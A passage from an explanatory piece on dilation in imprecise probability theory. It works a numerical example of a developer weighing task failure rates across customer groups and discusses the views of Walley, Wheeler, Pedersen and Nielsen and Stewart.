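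Suppose the developer earns $1.50 per task and pays $1,000 per failure. Without knowing the sender, the developer expects to gain 50 cents per task. If it learns the sender, its worst-case expectation is a loss of 50 cents, so it declines the task. It would therefore pay up to 50 cents to avoid learning who the sender is.

Critics consider dilation absurd enough to reject imprecise probabilities altogether. Wheeler points out in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities* that the theory of lower previsions avoids the other anomalies of updating that critics have raised, but not dilation. Walley regarded it as surprising but reasonable. In the example, the wide interval is the correct answer to a new question, because nobody ever knew the failure rate for paying customers. A paying customer who asks should hear that it could be twice the average or zero.

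It is a mistake to use the interval for one group to decide whether to serve everyone. The two groups' failure rates must average 0.001, so one can be 0.002 only if the other is 0. A developer that turns away both groups is guarding against two worst cases that can't both be true. If the developer instead decides in advance to serve everyone, it expects to gain 50 cents per task under every distribution in the set.

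Dilation also requires that the observation might be related to failure. Pedersen and Wheeler emphasise that it can't occur if the two are known to be independent, because each distribution in the set then gives the same failure rate before and after the observation. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, found errors in Pedersen and Wheeler's more general results, but this case doesn't depend on them. Auditors who record the type of customer along with each failure can estimate each group's failure rate directly, and the intervals will narrow as the audit grows.
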